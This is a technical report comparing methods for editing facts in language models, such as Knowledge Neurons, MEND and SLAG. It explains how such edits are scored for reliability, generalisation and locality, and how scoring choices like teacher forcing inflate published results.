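# Editing facts in language models: Knowledge Neurons, MEND and SLAG compared on reliability and locality

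## Facts in a language model and what it means to edit one

A language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Training on a large body of text enables it to answer many factual questions, but its answers are limited to what that text contained. Knowledge editing, or model editing, changes one such answer in a trained model without retraining it, ideally leaving everything else about the model unchanged. In *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) give cost as the main motive, because training a large model is very expensive and the world keeps changing after training ends.

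Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that a model trained in 2019 might still rate "Theresa May" above "Boris Johnson" when asked "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" They edited a small question-answering version of Google's T5 to change its answer from "Theresa May" to "Boris Johnson". The edited model also answered "Boris Johnson" to "Who is the UK PM?", a wording not used in the edit. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, according to the British government's page *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP* (2026), and Associated Press' *The Latest* (2026) counted him as the seventh in a decade. Keeping the 2019 model current by editing would have meant replacing this answer five times.

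Research on editing usually writes a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. Wang and colleagues write an edit as (s, r, o → o*), where o* is the new object, for example (United Kingdom, prime minister, Theresa May → Boris Johnson). The question put to the model is the edit input, and the answer it should now give is the target. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) uses sentences with a blank instead of questions. For the triple (Ireland, capital, Dublin), the model has to complete "The capital of Ireland is". Under this convention, a model knows a fact if it fills the blank correctly.

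The triple describes the world, but a network contains no table of triples. It only tends to continue particular strings of words in particular ways, and two strings with the same meaning can get different continuations. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) measured this before making any edits. Its model gave the same answer to two paraphrases of a question 69.5% of the time on zsRE, a set of questions about entities, and only 25.8% of the time on a set built for the paper from the Wikidata5m knowledge base. An edit can therefore change the answer to one wording and miss the others. It can also change answers it should leave alone. After Mitchell and colleagues edited the same T5 model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, it named him as vice president too. Researchers want an edit to work on the edit input (reliability), carry over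 to rewordings (generalisation) and leave unrelated answers unchanged (locality).

### Weights, neurons and value slots

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Training adjusts the weights little by little, and they stay fixed afterwards. An editor can permanently change an answer by changing some of them, but it is hard to know which ones, since a large model has billions of weights and none is labelled.

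Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector of d numbers, the hidden state, and passes it through a stack of identical blocks. Each block has a self-attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. In the standard design the feed-forward layers account for about two-thirds of the weights in the blocks. Leaving out some constants, Dai and colleagues write such a layer as

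FFN(h) = gelu(h W₁) W₂

where h is the hidden state and W₁ and W₂ are two matrices of weights. W₁ expands the d numbers of h into a longer list, usually 4d of them. The function gelu then acts on each number in the list separately: it passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones to nearly zero. W₂ brings the list back down to d numbers, which the block adds to the hidden state.

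One entry in that longer list is a neuron. Neuron i takes its input from column i of W₁, which acts as its key, kᵢ. Its activation is aᵢ = gelu(h · kᵢ), which is large when the hidden state points in much the same direction as the key. Row i of W₂ is the neuron's value slot, vᵢ, and the output of the whole layer is a weighted sum of the value slots:

FFN(h) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

In BERT-base, the model Dai and colleagues studied, h has 768 numbers and each feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons. The twelve blocks have 36,864 neurons in all, each with a key and a value slot of 768 numbers. Suppose one of these neurons became active on text about the British prime minister, and its value slot pushed the prediction towards "Theresa May". Overwriting those 768 numbers would then be a way to edit the fact with very little computation.

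Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested whether neurons in a trained model behave this way. They used a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, drew 160 keys at random, and retrieved the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the fragments and found at least one for every key, with an average of 3.6. The patterns were mostly superficial in the lower layers, such as a shared last word, and more often about a topic in the upper layers, such as television shows.

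The evidence on value slots is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each slot into a ranking of the whole vocabulary and checked whether its top token matched the word that actually followed the fragment that best activated the key. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers. From layer 11 upwards the rate of agreement rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from a random guess. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the top token of the layer's combined output differed from the top token of every single slot. W₂ is a plausible place to write a new answer, but because the output blends many slots, a rewritten slot will also contribute to the answers to other questions.

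The key-value reading is still used. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same weighted sum and presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of what the layer does.

### Fine-tuning as the simplest editor

Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, and nothing prevents an editor from using just one. The procedure needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues use

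loss = −log p(y | x)

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to target y after edit input x. If the model gives "Boris Johnson" a probability of 0.02, say, the loss is about 3.9; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Fine-tuning moves each weight a small step against its gradient, computes the gradient again, and repeats. In Mitchell and colleagues' version it stops when the target has become the model's preferred answer, or after 100 steps.

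This loss depends on only one input. It does not distinguish between a change that makes "Boris Johnson" more likely for this question alone and one that does so for every question about a head of government. Nor does it distinguish between a change that also covers "Who is the UK PM?" and one that works only for the exact wording of the edit input. The edit can therefore overfit, fitting the example but getting the cases around it wrong, which can damage both locality and generalisation. Keeping the weights close to their old values offers limited protection, because a small change in the weights can still cause a large change in behaviour. Penalising changes in predictions on other inputs is more direct, but the editor then needs those inputs for every edit.

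Fine-tuning fails much worse on some tasks than on others. Mitchell and colleagues measure edit success as accuracy averaged over the edit input and its rewordings. On distilGPT-2, a small model that continues passages of text, fine-tuning reached only 29%, and perplexity on other text (a measure of how poorly a model predicts it) rose by 0.94. On GPT-J, a much larger model of this kind, edit success was 80%. On GPT-Neo, another large one, adding the penalty for changing other predictions reduced the rise in perplexity from 0.195 to 0.026 but also lowered edit success from 55% to 40%. On question answering with BART-base, plain fine-tuning reached 96% and lost almost no accuracy elsewhere.

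This last figure makes it less surprising that Hase and colleagues found ordinary optimisers competitive. They tuned the type of optimiser, the step size and the number of steps for each dataset. For a single edit on zsRE, their best choice produced the target for 99.4% of edit inputs, compared with 94.3% for the editor they had designed. Accuracy on other questions fell by less than half a percentage point, but about a quarter of the model's other answers changed, many of them presumably from one wrong answer to another. Carefully tuned fine-tuning therefore handles a single correction to a question-answering model well if changed answers elsewhere do not matter much, so it is too sweeping to say that fine-tuning overfits.

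The side effects of fine-tuning often matter, and in the worst case cited here they were severe. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned selected layers of GPT-J and tested it on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts. The edited model gave the target answer for 99.9% of edit inputs and 97.5% of rewordings, but only 1% of its answers to unrelated inputs stayed the same. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that fine-tuning through small added matrices, as in LoRA, preserves more of a model's general abilities while it acquires new knowledge. That evidence concerns adaptation to whole datasets, and it is unclear how far it applies to editing one fact.

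### Families of editors

Surveys classify the alternatives to fine-tuning differently. Yao and colleagues first separate methods that change the model's weights from those that don't, while Yang and colleagues group methods into four families by mechanism. This report divides them into three broad approaches.

Locate-and-rewrite methods search for the weights behind a fact and then overwrite them. Knowledge Neurons, by Dai and colleagues, is the earliest one discussed here. Two successors became the usual standards for comparison. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing, 2022) finds the feed-forward layer that contributes most to recalling a fact, then adds a rank-one change (the product of two vectors) to that layer's second matrix so that the subject retrieves the new object. MEMIT (2023) extends ROME by calculating changes to several layers at once, which lets it write hundreds or thousands of facts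 together. These methods need no separate editor network, but their success depends on the search. Yang and colleagues caution that a layer chosen for one fact may also help recall others, so a precise rewrite can still have side effects.

Learned editors replace the search with a second network, or hypernetwork, trained on a large set of sample edits to produce useful weight changes for new ones. KnowledgeEditor (KE), which De Cao and colleagues published in 2021, uses the edit input and the old and new answers to determine how to mask, scale and shift the fine-tuning gradient. SLAG keeps KE's architecture but changes how it is trained. MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, transforms the gradient itself and uses its mathematical structure to keep the editor small. All of these methods need training edits, and Yang and colleagues doubt that the artificial ones in common use, such as a model's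 own second-choice answers, resemble the corrections a real user would want to make.

Other methods leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC keeps a store of edits and a classifier that predicts whether a new question falls under one of them; if so, a second model answers instead. IKE puts the new fact into the prompt along with a few demonstrations. T-Patcher adds a new neuron to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake. Such edits are easy to undo by deleting the stored entry or the added part. Their drawbacks include slower answers when the system must search a store and, in methods with a classifier, heavy dependence on it. Prompts can also change unrelated answers. In Yao and colleagues' tests with GPT-J on zsRE, IKE produced the target almost every time but left only 59% of unrelated answers unchanged. Hase and colleagues also argue that information supplied with the question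 does not alter the weights, so it cannot influence the model's outputs on all the other inputs to which the fact may be relevant.

### Three methods from 2021

Knowledge Neurons, MEND and SLAG appeared within eight months of one another, before ROME and MEMIT.

| Method | First posted | Conference | Models in the first experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Neurons | April 2021 | ACL 2022 | BERT-base (110 million parameters) |
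| MEND | October 2021 | ICLR 2022 | Seven models, from distilGPT-2 (82 million) to T5-XXL (11 billion) |
| SLAG | November 2021 | EACL 2023, under a new title | RoBERTa-base and BART-base (roughly 100 million each) |

Parameters here are essentially weights, and the largest of these models has about a hundred times as many as BERT-base. Mitchell and colleagues were mainly concerned with size, and wanted an editor that would still run on a single graphics processor when the model had more than 10 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues were mainly interested in how a model stores facts, and they offered editing as a preliminary case study. Hase and colleagues stayed with small models but made the task harder by applying one edit after another and by using the editor to correct real errors.

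The models also do different tasks. BERT fills in blanks, GPT-style models such as GPT-J continue a text, and T5 and BART turn an input text into an output text. Hase and colleagues used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to classify statements as true or false. Changing a true-or-false answer means switching the model between two options, while changing the name of a prime minister means getting it to produce one string out of an enormous number, so the same success rate can reflect edits of very different difficulty.

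## How edits are scored for success, generalisation and side effects

Reliability is tested on the edit input itself, generalisation on rewordings of it, and locality on unrelated questions. For an edit about the British prime minister, Mitchell and colleagues suggest "What sports team does Messi play for?" as an unrelated question.

Yao and colleagues write the three measures as averages. Let f(x) be the answer that the original model ranks highest for input x, and f\*(x) the answer that the edited model ranks highest. The edit input is xₑ, the target is yₑ, N is the set of rewordings of xₑ, and O is the set of inputs on which the edit should have no bearing. The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. Then

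reliability = average of 1{f\*(xₑ) = yₑ} over all edits

generalisation = average of 1{f\*(x) = yₑ} over x in N

locality = average of 1{f\*(x) = f(x)} over x in O

Reliability and generalisation compare the edited model's answers with the target answer. Locality compares the edited model's other answers with the original model's, whether or not those were correct. An edit that also corrects an unrelated mistake therefore lowers the locality score.

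### Measures in the 2021 papers

None of the three papers from 2021 reports exactly these numbers. Dai and colleagues score edits with two rates. The change rate is the share of edits after which the model no longer gives its old answer, and the success rate is the share after which it gives the target. The difference between the two is the share of edits that removed the old answer without producing the target. To measure side effects, they track the rise in perplexity separately on prompts with the same relation as the edit (the capitals of other countries, if the edit concerned the capital of Ireland) and on prompts with other relations. Perplexity can rise even when every top answer stays the same, so it can reveal damage that a count of changed answers would miss.

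Mitchell and colleagues merge reliability and generalisation into edit success, an average over the edit input and its rewordings, so the figure depends on how many rewordings there are. An editor that changed the answer to the exact wording of the edit input and to nothing else would score 50% with one rewording per edit and 10% with nine. For locality the same paper has one definition and reports another measure. It defines a local edit as one with a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the edited model on unrelated inputs. If p and p\* are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible output y,

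KL(p ‖ p\*) = Σ p(y | x) log( p(y | x) / p\*(y | x) )

which is zero when the two agree completely and grows as they move apart. The results, however, give drawdown: the loss of accuracy on other inputs or, for models that continue passages of text, the rise in perplexity.

Hase and colleagues use six separate measures. Three are update success rates, measured on the edit input (which they call the main input), on paraphrases, and on entailed data, meaning statements that follow from the new fact. Two are retain rates, the share of predictions that an edit leaves unchanged, measured on random other data and on local neutral facts. A local neutral fact has the same subject as the edit, but the edit gives no reason to change it. The last measure is the change in accuracy on other data, which is drawdown with the sign reversed.

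Their paraphrase score differs slightly from generalisation as defined above. It counts how often the edited model gives a paraphrase the same answer as it gives the edit input, whether or not that answer is the target. An editor can therefore fail to produce the target and still score fairly well. In one of their tests with ten edits in a row on zsRE, an editor produced the target for 0.1% of edit inputs but scored 36.55% on paraphrases.

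The table below extends a glossary from their appendix. Many later papers call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity".

| What it measures | Knowledge Neurons | KE | MEND | SLAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target given for the edit input | Success rate | Success rate | Edit success (merged) | Update success, main input |
| New answer given for rewordings | – | Equivalence accuracy | Edit success (merged) | Update success, paraphrases |
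| New answer carried to implied facts | – | – | – | Update success, entailed data |
| Other predictions unchanged | – | Retain accuracy | – | Retain rate, all data and local neutral |
| Accuracy or perplexity lost elsewhere | Rise in perplexity, same and other relations | Performance deterioration | Drawdown | Change in accuracy |

Entries in the same row can still be calculated differently. For example, KE's performance deterioration is a ratio of accuracies, whereas MEND and SLAG subtract one accuracy from the other. If accuracy falls from 21% to 20%, the difference is one percentage point, but the relative loss is almost 5%.

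### Questions, statements and their neighbours

The zsRE question "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" has the answer Sporting Al Riyadi Beirut and is reworded as "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" Most experiments use rewordings from back-translation, in which software translates a question into another language and back. Yao and colleagues object that these often change only a few words. Some zsRE rewordings change too much. For example, "What did Gifford Pinchot die of?" is reworded as "What disease did Gifford Pinchot have?", which could have several true answers.

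CounterFact contains 21,919 false statements to which models initially give a low probability. A model is unlikely to know a false target already, so a correct answer after the edit must come from the edit. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the format with an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The locality question then asks about Mike, who also works at the Illinois Institute of Technology and whose employer should not change.

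These neighbours make CounterFact a harder test of locality than zsRE, where the unrelated inputs usually come from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. Yao and colleagues found that T-Patcher, which adds a neuron for each mistake, left 96% of unrelated answers in GPT-J unchanged on zsRE but only 8% on CounterFact. They also placed the edited statement in front of an unrelated question. ROME's locality fell to 50% on this test, from above 93% on the standard zsRE and CounterFact tests, so a locality score is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were used.

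FEVER is a set of claims to classify as true or false, such as "Tardigrades are also known as space bears" (true) and "The Lion belongs to the genus Vulpes" (false). Hase and colleagues always set the edit target to the opposite of the model's answer, while Mitchell and colleagues choose true or false at random with equal probability. In about half of Mitchell and colleagues' FEVER edits, the target should therefore match the answer that the model already gives. An unedited model would have an edit success of about 50%, which makes the 76% that they report for fine-tuning on this task less impressive.

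Dai and colleagues took their prompts from ParaRel, a set of sentence templates written by experts. For the relation "member of", the templates include "[X] is a member of [Y]" and "[X] belongs to the organization of [Y]". The subject replaces X, and the model has to predict Y. Dai and colleagues dropped relations with fewer than four templates. The remaining 34 relations averaged 8.63 templates each and gave 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts. zsRE has far fewer wordings per fact, and in the version Hase and colleagues used, only about a third of the questions had any paraphrase.

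Hase and colleagues built their Wikidata5m set mainly to obtain local neutral facts. An edit input might be "Mary Good has relation 'award received' to", with the Garvan-Olin Medal among the accepted answers. Its paraphrase is "Mary Lowe Good has relation 'winner of' to", and its local neutral partner is "Mary Good has relation 'educated at' to", which the model should answer as it did before the edit. The paraphrases draw on lists of aliases, some of which are wrong. For example, J. R. R. Tolkien's aliases include Mabel Suffield, his mother. Such errors, rather than the model, may account for part of the low agreement between paraphrases on this set.

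CounterFact and Dai and colleagues' same-relation prompts are used to check whether an edit changes the same relation for other subjects, while Wikidata5m is used to check other relations for the same subject. After an edit to the capital of Ireland, the first approach would detect a change in the capital of Denmark and the second a change in the currency of Ireland. An editor could pass either test and fail the other. Facts about the same subject are more likely to change than random ones. After single SLAG edits on Wikidata5m, 63.5% of random predictions stayed the same, compared with 47.9% of local neutral predictions, which concern the same subject as the edit.

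The LeapOfThought dataset pairs a fact with a statement that depends on it. For example, if "A viper is a vertebrate" is true, then so is "A viper has a brain". The dataset can be used to test whether an edit also updates the facts it implies, although the quality of its statements varies. Hase and colleagues cite "A sunlight is a good health" as hard to call true or false.

### Zero drawdown with a fifth of the answers changed

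Suppose that a model answers 21 of 100 unrelated questions correctly, and that an edit changes 20 of its 79 wrong answers to different wrong answers. Accuracy stays at 21%, so drawdown is 0, but the retain rate is 80% because 20 of the 100 answers changed. Drawdown alone would not reveal this side effect.

Hase and colleagues edited a BART-base model that had an accuracy of 21.01% on zsRE. After a single SLAG edit, 80.48% of its other predictions stayed the same, and its accuracy fell by 0.29 points. Most of the predictions that changed were already wrong. About 96% of correct predictions stayed the same, compared with about 75% of incorrect ones.

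Drawdown suits a user who cares only about correct answers, but it is a poor measure of how far an edit has spread when the model had few correct answers to lose. Mitchell and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own edits of large T5 models, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points. They suggest that these models may not have finished learning to answer questions, so each edit could have served as a little extra training and hidden some of the harm. The retain rate, by contrast, penalises improvements. If an edit happened to correct five of 100 other answers and changed nothing else, the retain rate would be 95%, the same as if it had made five correct answers wrong.

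Neither measure can be interpreted without reliability. An editor that does nothing leaves every prediction the same, so it has a locality of 100%, a retain rate of 100% and a drawdown of 0. Its reliability is 0%, provided that every target differs from the model's existing answer, but an average of reliability and locality would give it 50%. Some real results come close to this. In Yao and colleagues' tests of KE with GPT-J on zsRE, locality was 94% and reliability was 7%. The high locality mostly reflects how little effect the edits had of any kind.

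### Plausible targets and true targets

KE and MEND were tested on question answering with target answers taken from a model's own beam search, which extends several promising answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. The lower-ranked answers are convenient targets because they are usually of the right type (another team for a question about a team) and nobody has to write them. But these answers already have a fairly high probability, so a small change to the model may be enough to rank one first. The true answer to a question that the model gets wrong may be much less probable.

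Hase and colleagues tested how much this matters by evaluating a SLAG editor on zsRE with both kinds of target. Success on the edit input was 97.41% when the target came from the model's candidates and 94.46% when it was the true answer. Success on paraphrases was 97.03% and 94.45%, respectively. Accuracy on other data fell by nearly the same amount in both cases, 0.30 and 0.24 points. They conclude that earlier work had overestimated how well editors correct mistakes.

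The gap of three points is small, but the failure rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.5%. The test covers one kind of editor on one dataset, so its result can't be used to correct other published scores. Success rates are hard to compare without knowing where the targets came from, because edits towards a model's second choices, true answers and CounterFact's improbable falsehoods differ in difficulty.

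### Teacher forcing

The formulas above rely on a model's answer being easy to identify, but most answers are several tokens long. In ordinary use, a model generates these tokens one at a time, adding each to the input before picking the next, until it produces a stop signal, so an early mistake affects everything after it.

Teacher forcing removes this effect. The tester supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step and asks only for the next one. For a target with tokens y₁ to y_T, the usual score is the share of positions at which the model's top choice is correct:

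token match = average over t of 1{top choice given x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ is yₜ}

Suppose the target is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and the model would answer "Illinois Institute of Technology". The model gets the first word wrong. The test then supplies "Massachusetts", after which almost any language model will continue with "Institute", "of" and "Technology". If each word is one token, the model scores 75%, even though it would have named the wrong university.

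Teacher forcing inflates the scores of partly correct answers. This doesn't happen when the model's top choice is correct at every position, because a model that always writes its top choice would produce the same tokens without being given the correct earlier ones. However, the test ends where the target ends, so it misses anything the model would have added.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices affect scores. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering collections, and tested each model only on questions it had answered incorrectly. They edited three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b) one fact at a time, restoring the original model after each edit. The six editors were MEND, ROME, MEMIT, a form of fine-tuning called FT-M, and two methods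 that store edits in added memory, GRACE and WISE. MEND did not run on Llama-3-8b.

Every edit was scored in two ways. The usual procedure gives the model the bare question, uses teacher forcing, cuts the output off at the target's length and counts the tokens that match the target. The realistic procedure puts an instruction before the question, lets the model write until it stops on its own, and has GPT-4o-mini judge whether the answer is correct.

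| Test set | Reliability, customary | Reliability, realistic | Generalisation, customary | Generalisation, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% | 79.2% | 40.0% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% | 40.5% | 28.3% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% | 77.9% | 35.1% |

These are averages over methods and models, whereas the 38.5% in the paper's abstract is for Llama-2-7b-chat alone. Reliability falls on the two older test sets as well as on QAEdit, so harder questions cannot be the main explanation. Scores also varied widely between methods. On QAEdit under the realistic procedure, GRACE scored below 2% on every model, while FT-M, ROME and MEMIT scored between 55% and 69%. Locality stayed high for most combinations under both procedures, as expected after a single edit.

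Yang and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time to separate the causes, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions. In their results below, each row adds one change to the row above.

| Scoring of reliability | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary procedure | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
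| No teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Judge instead of token match | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

The last step, letting the model generate until it stops on its own, lowers scores the most for every method except GRACE, whose score was already close to zero. GRACE's score drops earlier, when the instruction "Please answer the question:" is added and when teacher forcing is removed. For ROME, removing teacher forcing lowers the score by 8 points, and letting the model stop on its own lowers it by 23. Cutting answers at the length of the target inflates most scores more than teacher forcing does, although teacher forcing has become the best-known part of this critique.

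Some failures in freely written answers are more serious than others. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model began with the target, "April 1st", but then made a real error by saying that this date ends at noon on April 2nd. Another correctly gave "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then repeated the name. The judge's instructions class repeated answers as incorrect, although a human reader would learn the right fact from them. Part of the final drop therefore reflects a failure to stop rather than a failure to change the fact. This is unsurprising because the usual editing loss, −log p(y | x), trains the model to produce the target's tokens but not to stop after them, unless the target includes an end marker. Failing to stop would still be a serious defect in a product. But the last row probably understates how often edits changed the fact,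 and the first greatly overstates it.

### Locality without reference answers

Liu and colleagues make a similar case against locality scores. The locality formula at the start of this section compares the edited model with the original, but many papers instead compare the edited model with the dataset's reference answer. This substitute works only if the original model gave the reference answer.

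An unedited model often does not give the reference answer to a locality question. Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions and had a language model compare the answers with the references. Only 33% agreed. Of the answers that agreed, only 0.5% matched the reference string exactly, since an answer such as "MIT" does not match "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Token match under teacher forcing is more lenient, but it scored 40.6% on questions where the model and reference agreed and 37.6% where they disagreed, so it hardly distinguishes the two groups.

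CounterFact papers commonly compare the probabilities of two answers instead. After the edit to Watts Humphrey's employer, the model passes if it still gives the old answer, "Illinois Institute of Technology", a higher probability than the new target, "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", as Mike's employer. The model could pass even if its answer for Mike's employer has changed to Stanford.

The same problem affects reliability. On zsRE, the unedited model had an efficacy of 38.1%, presumably because it received credit for individual tokens. Under this scoring, the 40.6% that Liu and colleagues report for WISE is barely better than no edit.

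Their alternative returns to a comparison of the model before and after the edit. At the end of an unrelated question, both versions of the model assign a probability to every possible next token. One measure is the KL divergence between these two sets of probabilities, which is close to the definition of locality that Mitchell and colleagues gave in 2021 but did not use in their results tables. The other is easier to read. If A and B are the sets of the k most probable tokens before and after the edit,

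top-k overlap = (number of tokens in both A and B) / k

If k = 5 and four tokens are in common, the overlap is 80%. When k = 1, the overlap is the retain rate for the first token of the answer. Neither measure requires a reference answer or teacher forcing.

To compare old and new measures, Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits in one batch, varying the setting that controls how strongly it protects other knowledge by a factor of 10,000. On CounterFact with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the old comparison score moved only between 87.1% and 89.7%, while top-1 overlap ranged from 95.4% under the strongest protection to 74.1% under the weakest. On zsRE, top-1 overlap fell further, from 82.6% to 29.4%, but token match stayed between 39.4% and 43.4%, above the unedited model's 38.5%. A locality score cannot be measuring preservation if it improves after 2,000 unrelated edits. The edits may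 have taught the model something about the answer format, much as Mitchell and colleagues suspected with T5.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two editing methods. AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, is designed to confine its changes to directions that other knowledge does not use. On zsRE it scored higher than MEMIT on token match (45.3% against 43.3%) but lower on top-1 overlap (32.6% against 46.0%).

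Liu and colleagues also claim that the old scores correlate only weakly with the strength of protection, but their own data support this less well. On all three models they tested, the CounterFact comparison score ranked the settings in nearly the right order, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 1.00. Its weakness is that it usually changes little between settings, though on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it fell by 17 points over the same range. They also argue that ten editing methods keep roughly the same order on both datasets under top-k overlap but not under the old scores. This is partly unfair to the old scores, because they are different measures on each dataset, the comparison score on CounterFact and token match on zsRE.

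The proposed measures examine only the first token after the question, so a model that began its answer with "The" instead of "It" would appear to have changed even if it gave the same fact. They could also miss a change later in the answer. As with any other locality score, a method that changes nothing scores well. On CounterFact, WISE had the highest top-1 overlap of the ten methods, 97.7%, but an efficacy of 18%.

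## Knowledge Neurons: finding and rewriting the neurons behind a fact

Dai and colleagues built on the key-value interpretation of feed-forward layers. They hypothesized that if these layers store facts, a few neurons should account for a given answer, and rewriting those neurons' value slots should replace it. They tested both ideas on BERT-base with their fill-in-the-blank prompts, such as the one about the capital of Ireland. Their method scores every neuron by its effect on the correct answer, keeps the highest scorers for each prompt, and then discards those that matter for only some wordings of the fact. The remaining neurons are the fact's knowledge neurons.

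### Scoring neurons by integrated gradients

Take one neuron and one prompt. Let a be the neuron's activation when the model reads the prompt normally, and let P(z) be the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter holds that activation at z instead. The neuron's attribution score is

Attr = a ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

where P′ is the gradient, the rate at which the answer's probability rises as the activation grows. As α runs from 0 to 1, the activation climbs from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the changes in probability along the way. A neuron that supports the answer gets a positive score, and one that works against it gets a negative score.

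In practice, Dai and colleagues replace the integral with 20 steps:

Attr ≈ (a / 20) × [ P′(a/20) + P′(2a/20) + … + P′(a) ]

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 and the 20 gradients average 0.05. The score is then 0.1, which means raising the neuron from zero to its normal activation adds ten percentage points to the probability of "Dublin".

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the technique in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to find which parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, account for a network's output. To show why an integral is needed, they use a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole rise. Similarly, when a language model is almost certain of "Dublin", a little more activation in a helpful neuron changes almost nothing,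 but removing the neuron might change a lot. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the true integral, so 20 is at the low end.

Taken literally, the formula for a single neuron has a much shorter form. The integral of a gradient is the difference between the two endpoints, so

Attr = P(a) − P(0)

which is the probability that the answer loses when the neuron goes to zero. Running the model twice would be enough to find it. The integral becomes useful when many neurons change together, because it divides the total change among them, and Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the shares add up to the total.

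Dai and colleagues report a running time of 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, which suggests that their program scaled many neurons together. Computing 20 separate gradients per prompt for each of BERT-base's 36,864 neurons would take 6.6 million passes through the model, or about half a million per second, far more than their hardware could run. Scaling all the neurons of a layer at once would take only 2,160 passes (12 layers × 20 gradients × 9 prompts). If the program worked this way, a neuron's score is its share of its layer's contribution, and only approximately the loss from switching off that neuron alone.

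### From high scores to knowledge neurons

For each prompt, the method keeps the neurons whose score exceeds 0.2 times the highest score. Because this cut-off is relative, the method normally keeps the top neuron even if the model does not know the fact. Some of the neurons it keeps have little to do with the fact and may respond to the prompt's grammar or to particular words in it.

The refining step is meant to remove these false positives. Dai and colleagues repeat the scoring for every ParaRel wording of the fact and keep only the neurons that pass the cut-off on more than a set share of the prompts. This should keep neurons that track the fact and, if the wordings differ enough, remove those that track the wording.

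An average of 4.13 neurons per fact remain. This average is weak evidence of how many neurons BERT needs for a fact, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the required share for each relation until the average fell between two and five. In an earlier draft, they used a score cut-off of 0.3 and a fixed share of 50%, and obtained 5.99 neurons per fact.

The overlap between facts is more informative. Dai and colleagues built a baseline that ranks neurons by activation alone and then applies the same filters.

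| | Attribution | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability after zeroing | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the correct answer's probability after doubling | +31.17% | −1.27% |

Nearly half of the neurons the baseline finds for a fact also appear for a fact with a different relation, so the baseline mostly finds neurons that are active whatever the prompt. Attribution finds much more specific neurons, but they are more specific to the relation than to the fact. Two facts with the same relation share about 30% of their neurons. Editing the capital of Ireland could therefore alter neurons that also help produce the capital of Denmark.

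Some neurons may be specific to a type of answer rather than to a single fact. In the draft, neuron 1122 in layer 10 is on the lists for both the capital of Azerbaijan and the birthplace of the composer Kurt Schwertsik. The answers are Baku and Vienna, so this neuron might simply promote the names of capital cities. Most knowledge neurons are in the topmost layers, where Geva, Schuster and colleagues had found more keys that respond to topics.

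### Switching the neurons off and turning them up

For the last two rows of the table, Dai and colleagues set the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero, or doubled them, and measured the probability of the correct answer. The percentages are relative changes, so a fall of 29.03% would take a probability of 0.40 to about 0.28. Zeroing lowered the probability consistently across relations, and doubling raised it. Changing the baseline's neurons had almost no effect, and doubling them lowered the probability slightly.

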